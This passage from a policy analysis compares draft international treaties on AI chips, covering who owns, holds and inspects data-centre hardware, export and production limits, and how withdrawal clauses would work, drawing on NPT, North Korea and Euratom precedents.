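The MIRI agreement defines a cluster more tightly than the book draft, which counts only computing speed towards its limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, to make it harder to spread a forbidden run over many small sites. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. An owner could therefore keep 16 H200s unregistered under the book draft but only nine under the MIRI agreement.

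Both drafts leave title with the existing owners. Appendix D.2 of the MIRI agreement sets out rules by cluster size. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can stay where it is, in private hands, if its owner can fit the necessary security and monitoring equipment. If the site can't be made secure, the chips have to move. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 must be consolidated into a manageable number of secure facilities, and their owners can use them remotely. The appendix gives no rule for clusters between 1,000 and 10,000, which would include many company and university machines.

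Suppose a university has 100 H100s in a basement. Under D.2, it keeps title to the chips but loses possession to the operator of the facility they move to, which might be a cloud company or the university's own government. Neither is an international agency, so on the four questions this is still the safeguards model. That may not reassure the university, particularly if its government dislikes its research. A treaty could help by giving owners the right to use their chips for any permitted purpose and to move them to another declared facility.

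Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments offer to buy chips outright, particularly from small owners, and subsidise electricity for those who would rather keep their chips in a monitored site. Under their proposal, governments would buy broken chips too, at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. Such a purchase would make a national government the owner, but this counts the same as private ownership under the three models because an international body still has neither title nor possession.

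The deadline in Article V conflicts with the schedule in Appendix D. The article gives every party 120 days to consolidate all covered clusters, including those just above 16 H100-equivalents. Under the appendix, the authorities register clusters above 100 H100-equivalents by day 100 and spend the next two years finding the rest. A party that followed the appendix exactly would breach the article from day 121. The appendix is more realistic, so a drafter should put its dates into the article. Otherwise every party would start out in violation, and each could accuse the others whenever it wanted to.

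Either agency may also tell a party to consolidate its chips further, into fewer facilities, if there are too many to monitor. The drafts set no minimum number of facilities, so on paper the agency can have chips moved any number of times from buildings their owners control into buildings that others control. This clause comes closer than any other in Article V to a power over possession, and it probably needs a limit.

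### Permission to scrap, move and sell

Under both drafts, the owner of a chip in a covered cluster needs permission for some of the things that title normally allows.

The agency approves the method of scrapping chips, oversees their destruction and keeps a certificate of it. Nobody may salvage or resell parts without authorisation.

Both versions of Article V require a party to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. In the book draft, its agency, the ISIA, must have a chance to watch the transfer, whereas in the other version the Coalition Technical Body must approve it. If the chips cross a border, both states agree the route, the custody arrangements and the receipt with the agency. In an emergency a party can move them first and report it afterwards.

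The difference is smaller than Article V alone suggests. Under Article VI of both drafts, parties also need the agency's authorisation to "sell or transfer" AI chips, although sales among parties have a presumption of approval. Neither draft defines "transfer", so it is unclear whether the ISIA has to authorise moves from one building to another, as well as watch them, or only changes of owner.

Article VI also fails to cover companies, which sell most chips. It forbids a *party* to sell chips without authorisation, and the parties are states. The article on training avoids this problem by obliging each state not to permit forbidden runs by anyone in its jurisdiction. A drafter should copy that wording into Article VI.

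The drafts restrict chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips, because a chip is useful for a few years while a factory can supply a country for much longer, even after the country leaves the treaty. Sales of this equipment have no presumption of approval, even between parties. In the MIRI agreement, they need the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first means the United States and China. Either could stop the Dutch firm ASML from shipping a machine to a South Korean factory, even if the Netherlands and South Korea had both joined.

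Scher and colleagues added a power that the book draft lacks. Under Article VI.7, the Executive Council may limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country can stockpile enough for a quick breakout. Production would be enough to replace old chips and allow modest growth. Replacing a fifth of the January 2026 stock of about 15 million H100-equivalents each year would take 3 million. The limit applies only if the council agrees on one, so either member could keep production unlimited by refusing.

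### Who can refuse a training run

Under both drafts, an owner can run existing models or train a small one without approval. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs prior approval, so that clause counts as custody under the third question.

In the book draft, the ISIA decides, but the developer may go ahead if it gets no answer within 30 days. The ISIA can extend that deadline as often as it likes. The developer's government can appeal against excessive delay, but the developer can't. The MIRI agreement requires the American and Chinese inspectors at the site to both approve the run in writing, so it can't go ahead if either fails to respond.

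This result is odd for the four-question test, which asks whether an international agency can refuse a use, because here officials of two governments hold that power. To a French developer, this may seem much like an agency with two directors, but for an American developer it means that a Chinese government official can stop its work without going through an international body.

The Coalition Technical Body can pause a training run that it finds worrying and order chips to be switched off if it can't verify what they are doing. But each member of the Executive Council can veto its decisions, so the United States and China could apparently each block an order to shut down a data centre on their own territory. No other party has this protection. The technical body could, for example, shut down a data centre in Brazil or India against the government's wishes.

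The same problem affects remote deactivation, which the MIRI agreement adds to the book draft's list of possible methods. It would let the council disable chips whose use it can't verify. But the council acts by consensus, so a country with a seat on it would have to vote to disable its own chips.

As a result, the model that the MIRI agreement follows depends on the country. For most parties, it is safeguards with a good deal of custody added. The United States and China accept inspection and give each other a veto over medium-sized training runs, but can protect their chips from nearly everything else. The book draft treats countries more equally. Its Executive Council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. It decides most matters by majority, and no single country can block a decision. But ten members must be present, so any six could prevent a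 vote by staying away.

One argument for the smaller council is that the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, may be unwilling to accept orders from a body that can outvote it. The Soviet Union refused a similar arrangement in 1946. But other countries would notice that the two with the largest AI industries had exempted themselves.

### Inspectors from an agency or from a rival

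The book draft assigns inspection to the ISIA, which has its own staff. The ISIA monitors the declared facilities, oversees consolidation and carries out challenge inspections. It keeps what it learns about declared training runs confidential unless it decides that a run broke the treaty, in which case it gives every party enough information to judge.

In the MIRI agreement, the parties do the inspecting. Under Article X, they use "their own capabilities", including their intelligence services. The Coalition Technical Body sets standards, receives declarations and shares information. The United States and China also each run a separate verification effort.

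Parts of the MIRI text do not reflect this change. The notes on Article V still mention "CTB inspectors" overseeing consolidation, as if the technical body had its own inspectors. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 describes facilities as operating "under CTB supervision". A negotiator who read only the summary could easily conclude that the agreement creates something like the IAEA.

The label "IAEA model" fits the book draft fairly well, because an international agency with its own inspectors checks chips that others own and possess. The ISIA is organised more like the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both have a conference of all the parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat.

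The label fits the MIRI agreement badly because the agreement makes its parties responsible for verification, much as in US–Soviet arms control. Scher and colleagues cite the INF and START treaties for this, under which the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) limited their missiles and inspected each other without an international agency. The agreement does borrow methods from the IAEA, such as round-the-clock cameras. Scher and colleagues also model its Executive Council on the IAEA's board of governors, though the council starts with two members and the board has 35.

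The agreement combines arms control between the United States and China with a safeguards system that the two countries run for everyone else. It does not quite match US-Soviet arms control, in which each side inspected weapons that belonged to the other government. Chip inspectors would mostly visit private companies, many of them in countries other than the United States and China.

The arrangement satisfies two governments that would insist on checking for themselves, and it lets their intelligence services continue their current work. It would also probably be quicker to set up, since nobody would have to recruit and train an international inspectorate during the first 120 days.

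The drawback is that no neutral body judges whether an accusation is true. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States had claimed otherwise and invaded anyway, but other governments had an independent finding to weigh against the American claim, and the finding proved correct. Under the MIRI agreement, a small country accused of hiding chips would face inspectors from states that might have their own reasons for wanting to find some. Its right to approve the individual members of a challenge inspection team would give it some protection.

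Taiwan makes choosing inspectors particularly awkward. Any treaty has to cover TSMC's factories, but most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, so it probably couldn't sign. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan isn't a party to the NPT either, yet accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the IAEA and the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

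That precedent works because the inspectors come from the IAEA. If the parties did their own inspections, some of the people monitoring TSMC might be officials of the People's Republic of China, which claims Taiwan as its territory. Taiwan would presumably refuse, and China would be reluctant to leave the world's most important chip factories to American inspectors. An agency with its own staff, as in the book draft, would fit much better here. A treaty could use party inspectors for data centres and agency inspectors for factories.

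### Proposals that sketch an institution

The remaining proposals from these years are harder to classify, because the model depends on clauses that their authors haven't written.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only one international facility be allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The facility, perhaps in a country such as Singapore, would be among the most secure places on Earth, with biometric locks and no internet connection. Everywhere else, governments would require cloud companies to block training runs above a set size, with 10²⁴ FLOP as the suggested limit.

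The consortium would clearly possess the chips in its facility and decide how to use them. That does not settle whether it would own them or hold them for its members, and the paper's description of the facility concentrates on security. In some versions the consortium would also run a "compute bank", a central pool of computing power that outsiders could use remotely. The bank resembles the ownership model if it buys its chips and the custody model if members deposit them.

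Outside the facility, firms would keep their chips. Hausenloy and colleagues think governments would need no new domestic monitoring at first, since cloud companies already track the size of customers' jobs. That tracking wouldn't help when a company trains models on its own chips, as Google does. Hausenloy and colleagues expect governments to need more later, including a directory of chips and controls on exports to countries that stay out. They explicitly leave aside the rules for enforcing a ban, so the paper is best read as a description of an institution.

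The *Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation*, also from 2023, was one of Miotti's models for his own treaty, and he lists it as a "treaty blueprint". An open letter from October of that year called for a similar treaty, with international limits on training, a joint safety laboratory like CERN (the European particle physics centre) and a commission to monitor compliance. The laboratory would have to own, hold or rent chips, while the commission would check chips belonging to others.

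*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti and three co-authors, has a similar structure. It proposes a joint research body, a tribunal for disputes and a commission to oversee international limits on AI. The research body could involve ownership, while the commission is closer to safeguards.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Development above a set amount of computing would require audits of the model and of the developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Owners would keep their chips, but the power to pause development is a power over how the chips are used, so the treaty would fit the custody model for the largest runs and the safeguards model for the rest. Much would depend on whether an institute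 could pause a run in another country. If it could pause runs only at home, the answer to the third question would be "the nation".

In a 2025 paper on four possible institutions, Haydn Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement. Under it, an international AI agency would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and countries without a certificate couldn't import advanced chips. He compares the agency to the IAEA and the agreement to the NPT. The agency would not take ownership or custody of the chips. The agreement would put pressure on countries before chips are delivered, because a government would have to keep its certificate to import more.

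| Proposal | What the international body would do | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Run the only facility allowed to train advanced AI | Ownership or custody inside the facility; national control with mutual checks outside |
| Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation | Share a laboratory and monitor compliance | Ownership or custody for the laboratory; safeguards elsewhere |
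| *A Narrow Path* | Oversee limits and do joint research | The same mixture |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Audit large training runs and pause dangerous ones | Custody for large runs; safeguards for the rest |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Certify national regulation as a condition of importing chips | Safeguards, enforced through trade |

Scher and colleagues argue against controlling only new chips, and their argument applies to Belfield's agreement, though they don't mention it. They say the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, which doesn't shrink when factories make more monitored ones. A treaty therefore can't ignore existing chips on the grounds that they will soon be a small share of the total, as some people suggest. Scher and colleagues are right for as long as the old chips last, which is probably several years. Import controls also do little about a country that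 makes its own chips. The two approaches would combine well, and Article VI of the MIRI agreement already includes a presumption against sales to countries outside the treaty.

### Two proposals from 2026

Two more recent proposals are nearer to ownership or custody.

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has written a plain-English treaty for an international project to build AGI. Such a project needs a large supply of chips that its members can't take back halfway through. Its treaty therefore has to settle who owns and who holds those chips, but it could leave chips outside the project alone.

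In 2025 Forethought suggested Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964, as a model for governing AGI. Intelsat is a useful precedent on title because it tried two arrangements. At first its members owned the satellites jointly, in proportion to what each had paid. Under a later agreement, the organisation itself became the owner in 1973. An AGI project could hold its chips either way. Joint ownership might be easier to sell to a legislature, since the country would own a share of what it paid for. But a member in a dispute with the others could then claim some of the chips as its own, which title in the organisation's name would prevent.

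The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy proposes an international organisation for computing power. The classification of any such body depends on how it gets its chips. If it buys them, it fits the ownership model. If members place chips with it but keep title, it fits the custody model. If it only reserves time on machines that members continue to run, the members keep both title and possession, and the organisation is a customer.

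Both proposals differ from the MIRI agreement in the purpose of the chips. An AGI project would build something close to what the MIRI agreement is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues mention joint development as one alternative to their plan, citing MAGIC as an example, but reject it because nobody yet knows how to make very advanced AI safe, whoever owns the computers. Supporters of a joint project could reply that somebody will build such AI anyway, and that one careful project is better than several reckless ones. That dispute is more about AI safety than about chips. The two sides may differ mainly over timing, since Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for eventually lifting their restrictions.

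### Why the drafters left chips with their owners

Scher and colleagues want people to keep benefiting from existing AI, which requires working chips. They also use the chips as an incentive to join. Under Article I of both drafts, only parties to the treaty may own or operate AI chips that could be dangerous without supervision. Countries that join keep their data centres and their place in the market, while those that stay out risk losing their supply. Joining would be much less attractive if it meant handing over the chips.

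Some people who worry about superintelligence will think this too generous. A government that decides to break the treaty can start at once if the chips still work, but it might need a decade or more to rebuild if the parties had destroyed the chips and closed the factories. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, but answer that inspectors can track chips and check their use, and that a longer breakout time isn't clearly worth switching off all the AI chips in the world.

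This answer is weak because it compares only two options, leaving chips with their owners and getting rid of them, and omits custody, which lies between the two. An agency-run data centre could keep serving customers, and a government that wanted to misuse it would have to break the treaty openly. Scher and colleagues may have good reasons for passing over custody, such as cost and secrecy, but they don't state them.

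Other critics worry about tyranny, because a government that knows where every large cluster is, and has moved the small ones into a few buildings, has a powerful tool against its own citizens. Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarian governments could abuse the treaty's controls, and they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral oversight. They mainly reply that the alternative is worse, because superintelligence built by a private company might leave control of the world's most powerful technology with one to ten people.

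That reply is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon. It is less useful for choosing among treaties, since other treaties might also prevent superintelligence while giving governments less power over chip owners. For example, a treaty could let an owner choose which declared facility to use, including one in another country, or require a court order before a government cut off an owner's access. Neither provision would weaken the international checks much.

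The drafters don't claim to have settled such details. The book draft's annotations say that its writers aren't policymakers or well versed in international law. Both drafts warn that real governments would probably split the material among several treaties, as they did with nuclear weapons. A government could then accept the register and the inspectors in one treaty and argue about custody in another.

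MIRI also expects governments to move gradually. In its plan, the United States and China would begin by tracking chips at home and sharing limited information, then disclose more about their largest systems and notify each other of major training runs in advance. They would then negotiate binding limits and test ways of verifying them. In the fuller version of the plan, by Scher and colleagues, compulsory consolidation takes effect in the fourth of six stages, so the chips would stay where they are for the first three.

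## Providing for withdrawal

A government considering joining a chip treaty will want to know how it can withdraw and what it can take with it. Under the safeguards model, a state that withdraws keeps all its chips, and the inspectors leave. Under the custody model, the result depends on the *return clause*, which sets when the agency must return the chips to their owners. Under the ownership model, the departing state has no claim to the chips, but its police and army control the territory where they are located.

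### North Korea's last day of notice

Under Article X of the NPT, a party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The events must relate to the treaty's subject, but the state judges that for itself. It must give three months' notice. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace this wording to the 1963 treaty that banned all but underground nuclear tests. The NPT's drafters added that a departing state must also notify the UN Security Council and state which events it is citing.

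North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT in March 1993, during a dispute with the IAEA over inspections. It suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, and claimed that it had only that one day left to wait. The IAEA's board didn't accept that North Korea's duties had ended. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011) recounts that the board found the country in "further non-compliance" that February and reported it to the Security Council. The NPT's members never issued a common statement on whether the withdrawal was valid.

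A drafter can prevent the argument about the missing day by adding one sentence, which provides that a suspended notice of withdrawal lapses and the state must give notice again. None of the chip drafts includes such a sentence.

But that argument made little difference to the outcome. If North Korea had served a fresh notice in January 2003, it would have lawfully left the treaty by April with the same reactor and about 8,000 spent fuel rods. The NPT doesn't require a departing state to give anything up. North Korea had already expelled the inspectors in December 2002. It separated plutonium from the rods and, in October 2006, tested a bomb. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, but they did not make North Korea disarm.

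A chip treaty with a plain safeguards model and an NPT-style exit clause would have a worse version of the same weakness. North Korea took nearly four years to go from announcing its withdrawal to testing a nuclear weapon, but a state that kept 100,000 working chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP by the afternoon of its first day outside the treaty.

### Inspections that continue after a state leaves

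IAEA inspections in North Korea depended on the country's membership of the NPT. The IAEA's template for safeguards agreements under the treaty, INFCIRC/153, keeps an agreement in force only while the state is a party to the treaty. When the state leaves, the IAEA loses its right to inspect under that agreement.

An older kind of agreement, INFCIRC/66, covers particular items, such as an imported reactor and the plutonium it produces. Inspections apply to those items whatever treaties the country belongs to. Since 1973, IAEA policy has been to continue them for as long as the supplied items, or material produced with them, remain in use. India never joined the NPT, but it still has inspectors at the Tarapur reactors, which it bought from the United States in the 1960s. If a country has both kinds of agreement, the template suspends the older one while the newer one is in force, so that the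 older one can take effect again if the country leaves the NPT.

This would be fairly easy to copy for chips, because the register would already list them by serial number. Each party could sign a second agreement, dormant while it remained a member, that would let inspectors keep checking every chip on the register when it gave notice. The second agreement would need its own limits on training, or the inspectors would be monitoring runs that the departed state was now free to carry out. It wouldn't cover chips that the state made or smuggled in later, and a government could still refuse to admit the inspectors. But that refusal would breach an agreement in force, and other governments find it easier to act on a clear breach than on a lawful exit that alarms them.

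In Resolution 1887, adopted unanimously in September 2009, the Security Council went a little further. It urged countries that export nuclear goods to require that safeguards on them continue after an importer ends its safeguards agreement. It also encouraged exporters to reserve a right to take back material and equipment if the importer withdraws from its agreement or breaks it. Exporters can choose whether to put these recommendations into their contracts, and none appears to have recovered a reactor this way.

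A *right of return* would suit chips better than reactors because chips are much easier to transport. The United States could require, as a condition of every export licence, that the buyer's government send the chips back if it left the treaty. The sale contract would have to set a buyback price, since the buyer owns the chips. The condition would work best against countries that import all their chips and expect to need more. It would do nothing about an American withdrawal, because the United States would be both the exporter and the departing state. It would also do little about a Chinese withdrawal if Huawei had made the chips in China.

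### Britain leaves Euratom

The United Kingdom's departure from Euratom is the closest precedent for a state leaving the ownership model. Euratom had legal title to the civil plutonium and enriched uranium in the UK, including well over 100 tonnes of separated plutonium. Its treaty had no rule for what happened to that title if a member left, so the two sides had to negotiate one.

Britain and the European Union settled the ownership of nuclear material in Britain in Article 83 of the withdrawal agreement. When the transition period ended on 31 December 2020, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) stopped owning the material, and title passed to whoever already had the right to use it. Where that was a company or government in a remaining member state, the European Commission kept some of its old powers, such as the right to have the material deposited in a store it could supervise.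 Britain also took over Euratom's inspection equipment and paid for it.

Euratom therefore ended its role in Britain and left behind the nuclear material it had owned there. This was a sensible settlement between friends. Britain had had nuclear weapons since 1952, so nobody feared that it would use the plutonium to acquire them. It had also set up its own inspectorate and signed a new agreement with the IAEA by the time Euratom's inspectors stopped work. The process took nearly four years from the British notice of March 2017, and both sides wanted the power stations to keep running throughout.

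An international body that owned chips could hardly follow this example, since the other parties would want to avoid giving the chips to their users. But if its treaty had no rule on who owns the chips when the host withdraws, the body would be negotiating with a government that already had the chips on its territory and could wait for the notice period to run out. The treaty should therefore settle in advance whether the body may remove its chips, whether the host must help with transport and export papers, and whether the host's firms may buy any of the chips.

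### What Article XV requires

The MIRI agreement is of unlimited duration, and the first part of its exit clause, Article XV, repeats the NPT's language about extraordinary events and supreme interests. It then departs sharply from the NPT. A state must give 12 months' notice, and during those months it must help the other parties to certify that it will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI after it has left. In particular, it must "remove all covered chip clusters and ASI-enabling assets" from its territory to control that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

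Until the day of notice, the firm in the running example owns and holds its 100,000 chips. A year later, the chips have either been destroyed or are held by someone else in another country. If an international agency holds them, an arrangement that followed the safeguards model has become one of custody. But "Executive Council-approved control" could also mean a warehouse belonging to another government, which would fit neither the custody nor the safeguards model on the four questions. The clause also doesn't specify whether the firm may keep using the chips remotely, or what would entitle it to get them back.

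Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties "go beyond what we readily find in the historical record of withdrawal provisions". They want the duties because if one state left and raced to superintelligence, others could follow, and because the remaining states would have less reason to attack a departing state that had no chips. The nearest precedents are weaker or come from quite different circumstances, since Resolution 1887 only recommended a right of return and Iraq surrendered its uranium after losing a war.

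The duty covers more than equipment for making AI chips. Article XV gives "advanced computer chip manufacturing equipment" as an example of what it covers, and Article II counts a chip as advanced if it is made with a 28-nanometre process or finer. Factories have run the 28-nanometre process since about 2011 and use it to make chips for cars and televisions. If South Korea left the agreement, it would apparently have to dismantle most of the industry that produces its largest export. A drafter who wants to stop only AI chip production should use the agreement's narrower term, "AI chip manufacturing equipment".

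The duty also leaves out sets of up to 16 H100-equivalents, which aren't covered clusters, so the departing state keeps them. Once it withdraws, the rule against combining them no longer applies to it. A hundred sets of 16 contain 1,600 chips, which could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if they were in one building.

Nobody could honestly certify, either, that the state will be unable to deploy a system above the thresholds. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose training compute Scher and colleagues put at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is free to download and fits in the memory of 16 H100s. The certificate should concern new training, because access to chips limits training much more effectively than deployment.

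A more serious problem arises if the departing state is the United States or China. Both are founding members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and the agreement doesn't suspend a member's vote when it gives notice. For the whole 12 months, the departing state could refuse to approve any destination for its own chips and veto the technical body's decisions about how to destroy them. Once it left, the council would have only one member. The agreement should remove a member's vote on its own withdrawal as soon as it gives notice, and provide for new members to join the council before either founding member leaves.

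### The exit clauses of the other drafts

Article XV of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft has the same notice period and the same duty. Its agency, the ISIA, oversees the removal and approves the destination. No single country can veto the ISIA council's decisions, so even a great power could not block the plan for its own chips.

Miotti's treaty follows the NPT. A withdrawing state explains its extraordinary events to the UN Secretary-General, waits six months and leaves with all its hardware. Article XV of the later drafts is stricter about chips, but a state need only notify the agency and doesn't have to give reasons. There seems to be no good reason to drop the explanation, which is little trouble for the departing state and gives the others something to respond to while they still have time to persuade it to stay.

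| Text | Notice | Explanation required | What the state must do with its chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | 6 months | Yes | Nothing |
| Book draft | 12 months | No | Move them to control the ISIA approves, or make them permanently inoperable |
| MIRI agreement | 12 months | No | Move them to control the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Extraordinary events needed; no form specified | No rule proposed |

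The last row comes from *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which surveys the exit clauses of earlier treaties and recommends terms for a limit on training. Finke imagines that a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre for them. The shortest construction time for a large data centre so far is about four months, so members with a four-month notice period could resume training in time to stay ahead. Among 86 international agreements in a study he cites, about 28 per cent had shorter notice periods.

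Finke would let a state leave the treaty so that it can keep up with a rival outside it. Under Article XV, that state would leave without its chips and fall behind faster than if it had stayed, so it would have almost no reason to use the clause honestly. Scher and colleagues would presumably answer that the parties should stop the outsider, and then nobody would need to leave. That answer is consistent, but it makes the right of withdrawal close to a formality, and drafting it as one would be more candid. Finke himself wouldn't recommend a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing such AI.

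He would also have the whole agreement end after five years unless the parties extended it or agreed on conditions for relaxing it. A government that disliked the treaty might then wait for it to expire instead of leaving early. But expiry would end the controls on everyone's chips at once, so the parties would need a rule for that too. The MIRI agreement avoids this problem because it has no end date, and it provides for a review conference every three years.

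### Duties that outlast the treaty

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general law on leaving treaties. China is a party to it. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials accept much of it as binding custom.

Under Article 70, a state that leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it, but its exit doesn't affect any right, obligation or "legal situation" that carrying out the treaty had already created. Resolution 1887 applied the same idea to the NPT by affirming that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving.

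Suppose a state gives notice under Article XV, keeps all its chips for 12 months and then declares that it has left. It has certainly broken the agreement, because the duty to remove the chips fell due while it was still a party. Other states could demand a remedy for that breach indefinitely. Whether the state must still *remove* the chips is less clear. Its lawyers would say that removal was part of performing the treaty, and that Article 70 has released it from further performance. The other side's lawyers would say that the duty had accrued before the state left. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court is unlikely to decide between them in time to affect the outcome.

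One of the drafter's two options is a *survival clause*, which would keep the duty in force until the state has carried it out. The treaty that set up the International Criminal Court contains a similar provision. The Philippines left that court in March 2019, but its duty survived, though it was honoured only under a new government. In March 2025 Philippine police arrested the former president, Rodrigo Duterte, on a warrant for crimes he had allegedly committed while the country was a member.

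The other way is to make withdrawal take effect only when the agency has certified the removal. There is some precedent for this. Finke notes that a state leaving the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons must wait 12 months, and that if it is then in an armed conflict it stays bound until the conflict ends. Under such a condition, a state that kept its chips would remain a party in breach, subject to inspection and to the limit on training, even if it announced that it had left. The agency would need a deadline for issuing the certificate, because otherwise it could keep a compliant state bound indefinitely by finding fault with the paperwork.

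Either version needs to guard against states leaving without using Article XV. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, in narrow conditions. Finke gives one likely example, in which a state outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members. A government could cite this to withdraw immediately and keep its chips. But Article 62 applies only to changes that the parties did not foresee, so the treaty can mostly prevent this by naming the possibility and requiring states to use the ordinary exit clause when it happens.

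### If the state refuses in the first month

Legal drafting can do little to stop a government from giving notice on the first day and then keeping the removal crews out. During the notice year, the 100,000 chips in the example, running at half their 8-bit speed, could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 3,000 times the limit for a single run.

The other parties would begin with the dispute procedure, which gives the state five days to explain itself. Unless the state had a veto, the Executive Council could then order it to give up the hardware, or call for sanctions. The Vienna Convention also allows the others to suspend a treaty after a serious breach, but that would lift their own limits on training and allow the race they joined the treaty to prevent. They could stop selling the state chips and spare parts, but the machines it already had would run for years. Scher and colleagues concede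 that barriers to withdrawal are hard to build in practice, and cite North Korea as a case where the consequences were not enough to prevent it.

They suggest stronger barriers that a treaty could add: off-switches, licences that several parties must renew, and siting chips in third countries. Their advantage is that a state would have to agree to them when it joined, while it still wanted others to join, whereas Article XV calls for cooperation when a state has least reason to give it.

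Partial cooperation is also less useful than it looks. If the state shipped out 90 per cent of its chips, the remaining 10,000 could still finish a forbidden run in 28 hours. If it shipped out 99 per cent, the remaining 1,000 could do so in 12 days. A government could therefore comply for 11 months, appear to be acting in good faith, and then keep the last few thousand chips.

The order of the steps matters, but Article XV gives 12 months for all of them and sets no intermediate dates. A better clause would require the owner to power off the chips within days of the notice and let inspectors remove the networking equipment. Shipping could follow over several months. Destruction should come last, because governments change their minds. The United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 under a new president, and later left again. Under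 the Vienna Convention, a state can revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. A new government might well want to do so, but it couldn't recover chips that the previous government had already destroyed.

Cutting off all 100,000 chips at once would also stop whatever ordinary services they were running. The treaty could spare those services by letting customers move to data centres in other countries first, but the chips would stay on during the move.

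### Who pays the owners

Article XV contains no rule on compensation. The owner is usually a private company that didn't decide on the withdrawal and may have opposed it.

An American company that had to scrap its chips would claim compensation under the Fifth Amendment, and the government would probably have to pay. The government's lawyers might cite *United States v. Caltex* (1952), in which the Supreme Court refused to compensate oil companies for depots that the army had blown up in Manila in 1941 to keep them from the Japanese. But the army destroyed those depots in the path of an invasion, and a year-long programme under a treaty that the government had chosen to leave looks much more like an ordinary taking. Nationwide compensation would cost about the same as an international buyout, close to $340 billion, excluding the factories.

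Chips that go abroad keep some value, but the owner may have trouble recovering it. *Article I* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies reserves AI chips like these for parties, which seems to exclude a company from a country that has withdrawn. The notes to *Article VI* would still allow people in non-party countries to use monitored chips in member countries over the internet, though the parties might restrict this later. So the company might have to sell its chips and rent time on them from the buyer.

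A forced sale could still be tolerable for a small country. Both drafts presume approval for sales between parties, so the company could spend the notice year looking for a buyer elsewhere, with the agency as buyer of last resort. The example's 100,000 chips would barely affect the price. But if the United States left, nearly three-quarters of the world's stock would come on the market in one year, and the other countries would have neither the money to buy it nor the electricity to run it.

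Chips are much easier to move than chip factories. Packed in eight-chip servers of about 130 kilograms each, 100,000 H100s weigh roughly 1,600 tonnes, or about fifteen loads for a large cargo plane. A leading factory has many of ASML's best machines, each of which weighs more than 150 tonnes and takes months to install and adjust. Twelve months is probably enough time for a country to destroy such factories, but not to move them.

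### Would strict terms keep states out?

Treaty negotiators usually treat an easy exit as a way to get more members. Finke argues that governments will probably prefer an AI treaty with a plausible way out, because their view of the risks and benefits may change faster than it would for, say, ozone. He adds that governments are more likely to break a treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty. It is also unclear why any superpower would sign away the means of changing its mind. The Soviet Union turned down a much more generous offer in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

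The drafters answer that a state should compare joining the treaty with staying out. In their scheme, members don't sell chips to outsiders, and if an outsider builds up its own stock, the members may disrupt it. A state therefore has chips only while it is a member. On this view, the exit terms take away only what membership provided, leaving the state roughly where it would have been had it never joined.

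This is a good answer for most countries. Brazil and Poland, for example, depend on imported chips and could not defy a coalition of the United States and China, so the strict exit clause takes away little that they would otherwise have kept.

This answer works poorly for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Both would have most of their chips with or without a treaty, and neither could be sure of disrupting the other's, so Article XV is a real sacrifice for them. They might still accept it to secure each other's commitment. An American president who believed that superintelligence might kill everyone would want it to be very hard for China to leave the treaty, and could get that only by making it hard for the United States as well.

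Scher and colleagues assume leaders who hold that belief, but they acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025. One of the drafters has since admitted to having little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms and expects governments to haggle over them. If leaders are less frightened, insisting on Article XV would probably produce a treaty without the United States or China, or one that both sign but neither believes the other would comply with. A milder clause, with continued inspection of registered chips and an immediate power-down of the largest clusters, might then achieve more.

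### Twelve months at one data centre

Now suppose that the country hosting the 100,000 chips is middle-sized, has no veto, gives 12 months' notice of withdrawal under each model, and complies fully with the treaty.

| Model | During the year | The day after exit | Time to a 10²⁴ FLOP run, if the state wants one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards, NPT-style exit | Inspectors carry on as before | The firm has all its chips and no inspectors | 3 hours |
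| Custody, chips go back to the owner at exit | The agency keeps the keys until the last day | The firm has all its chips | 3 hours if the machines are already running |
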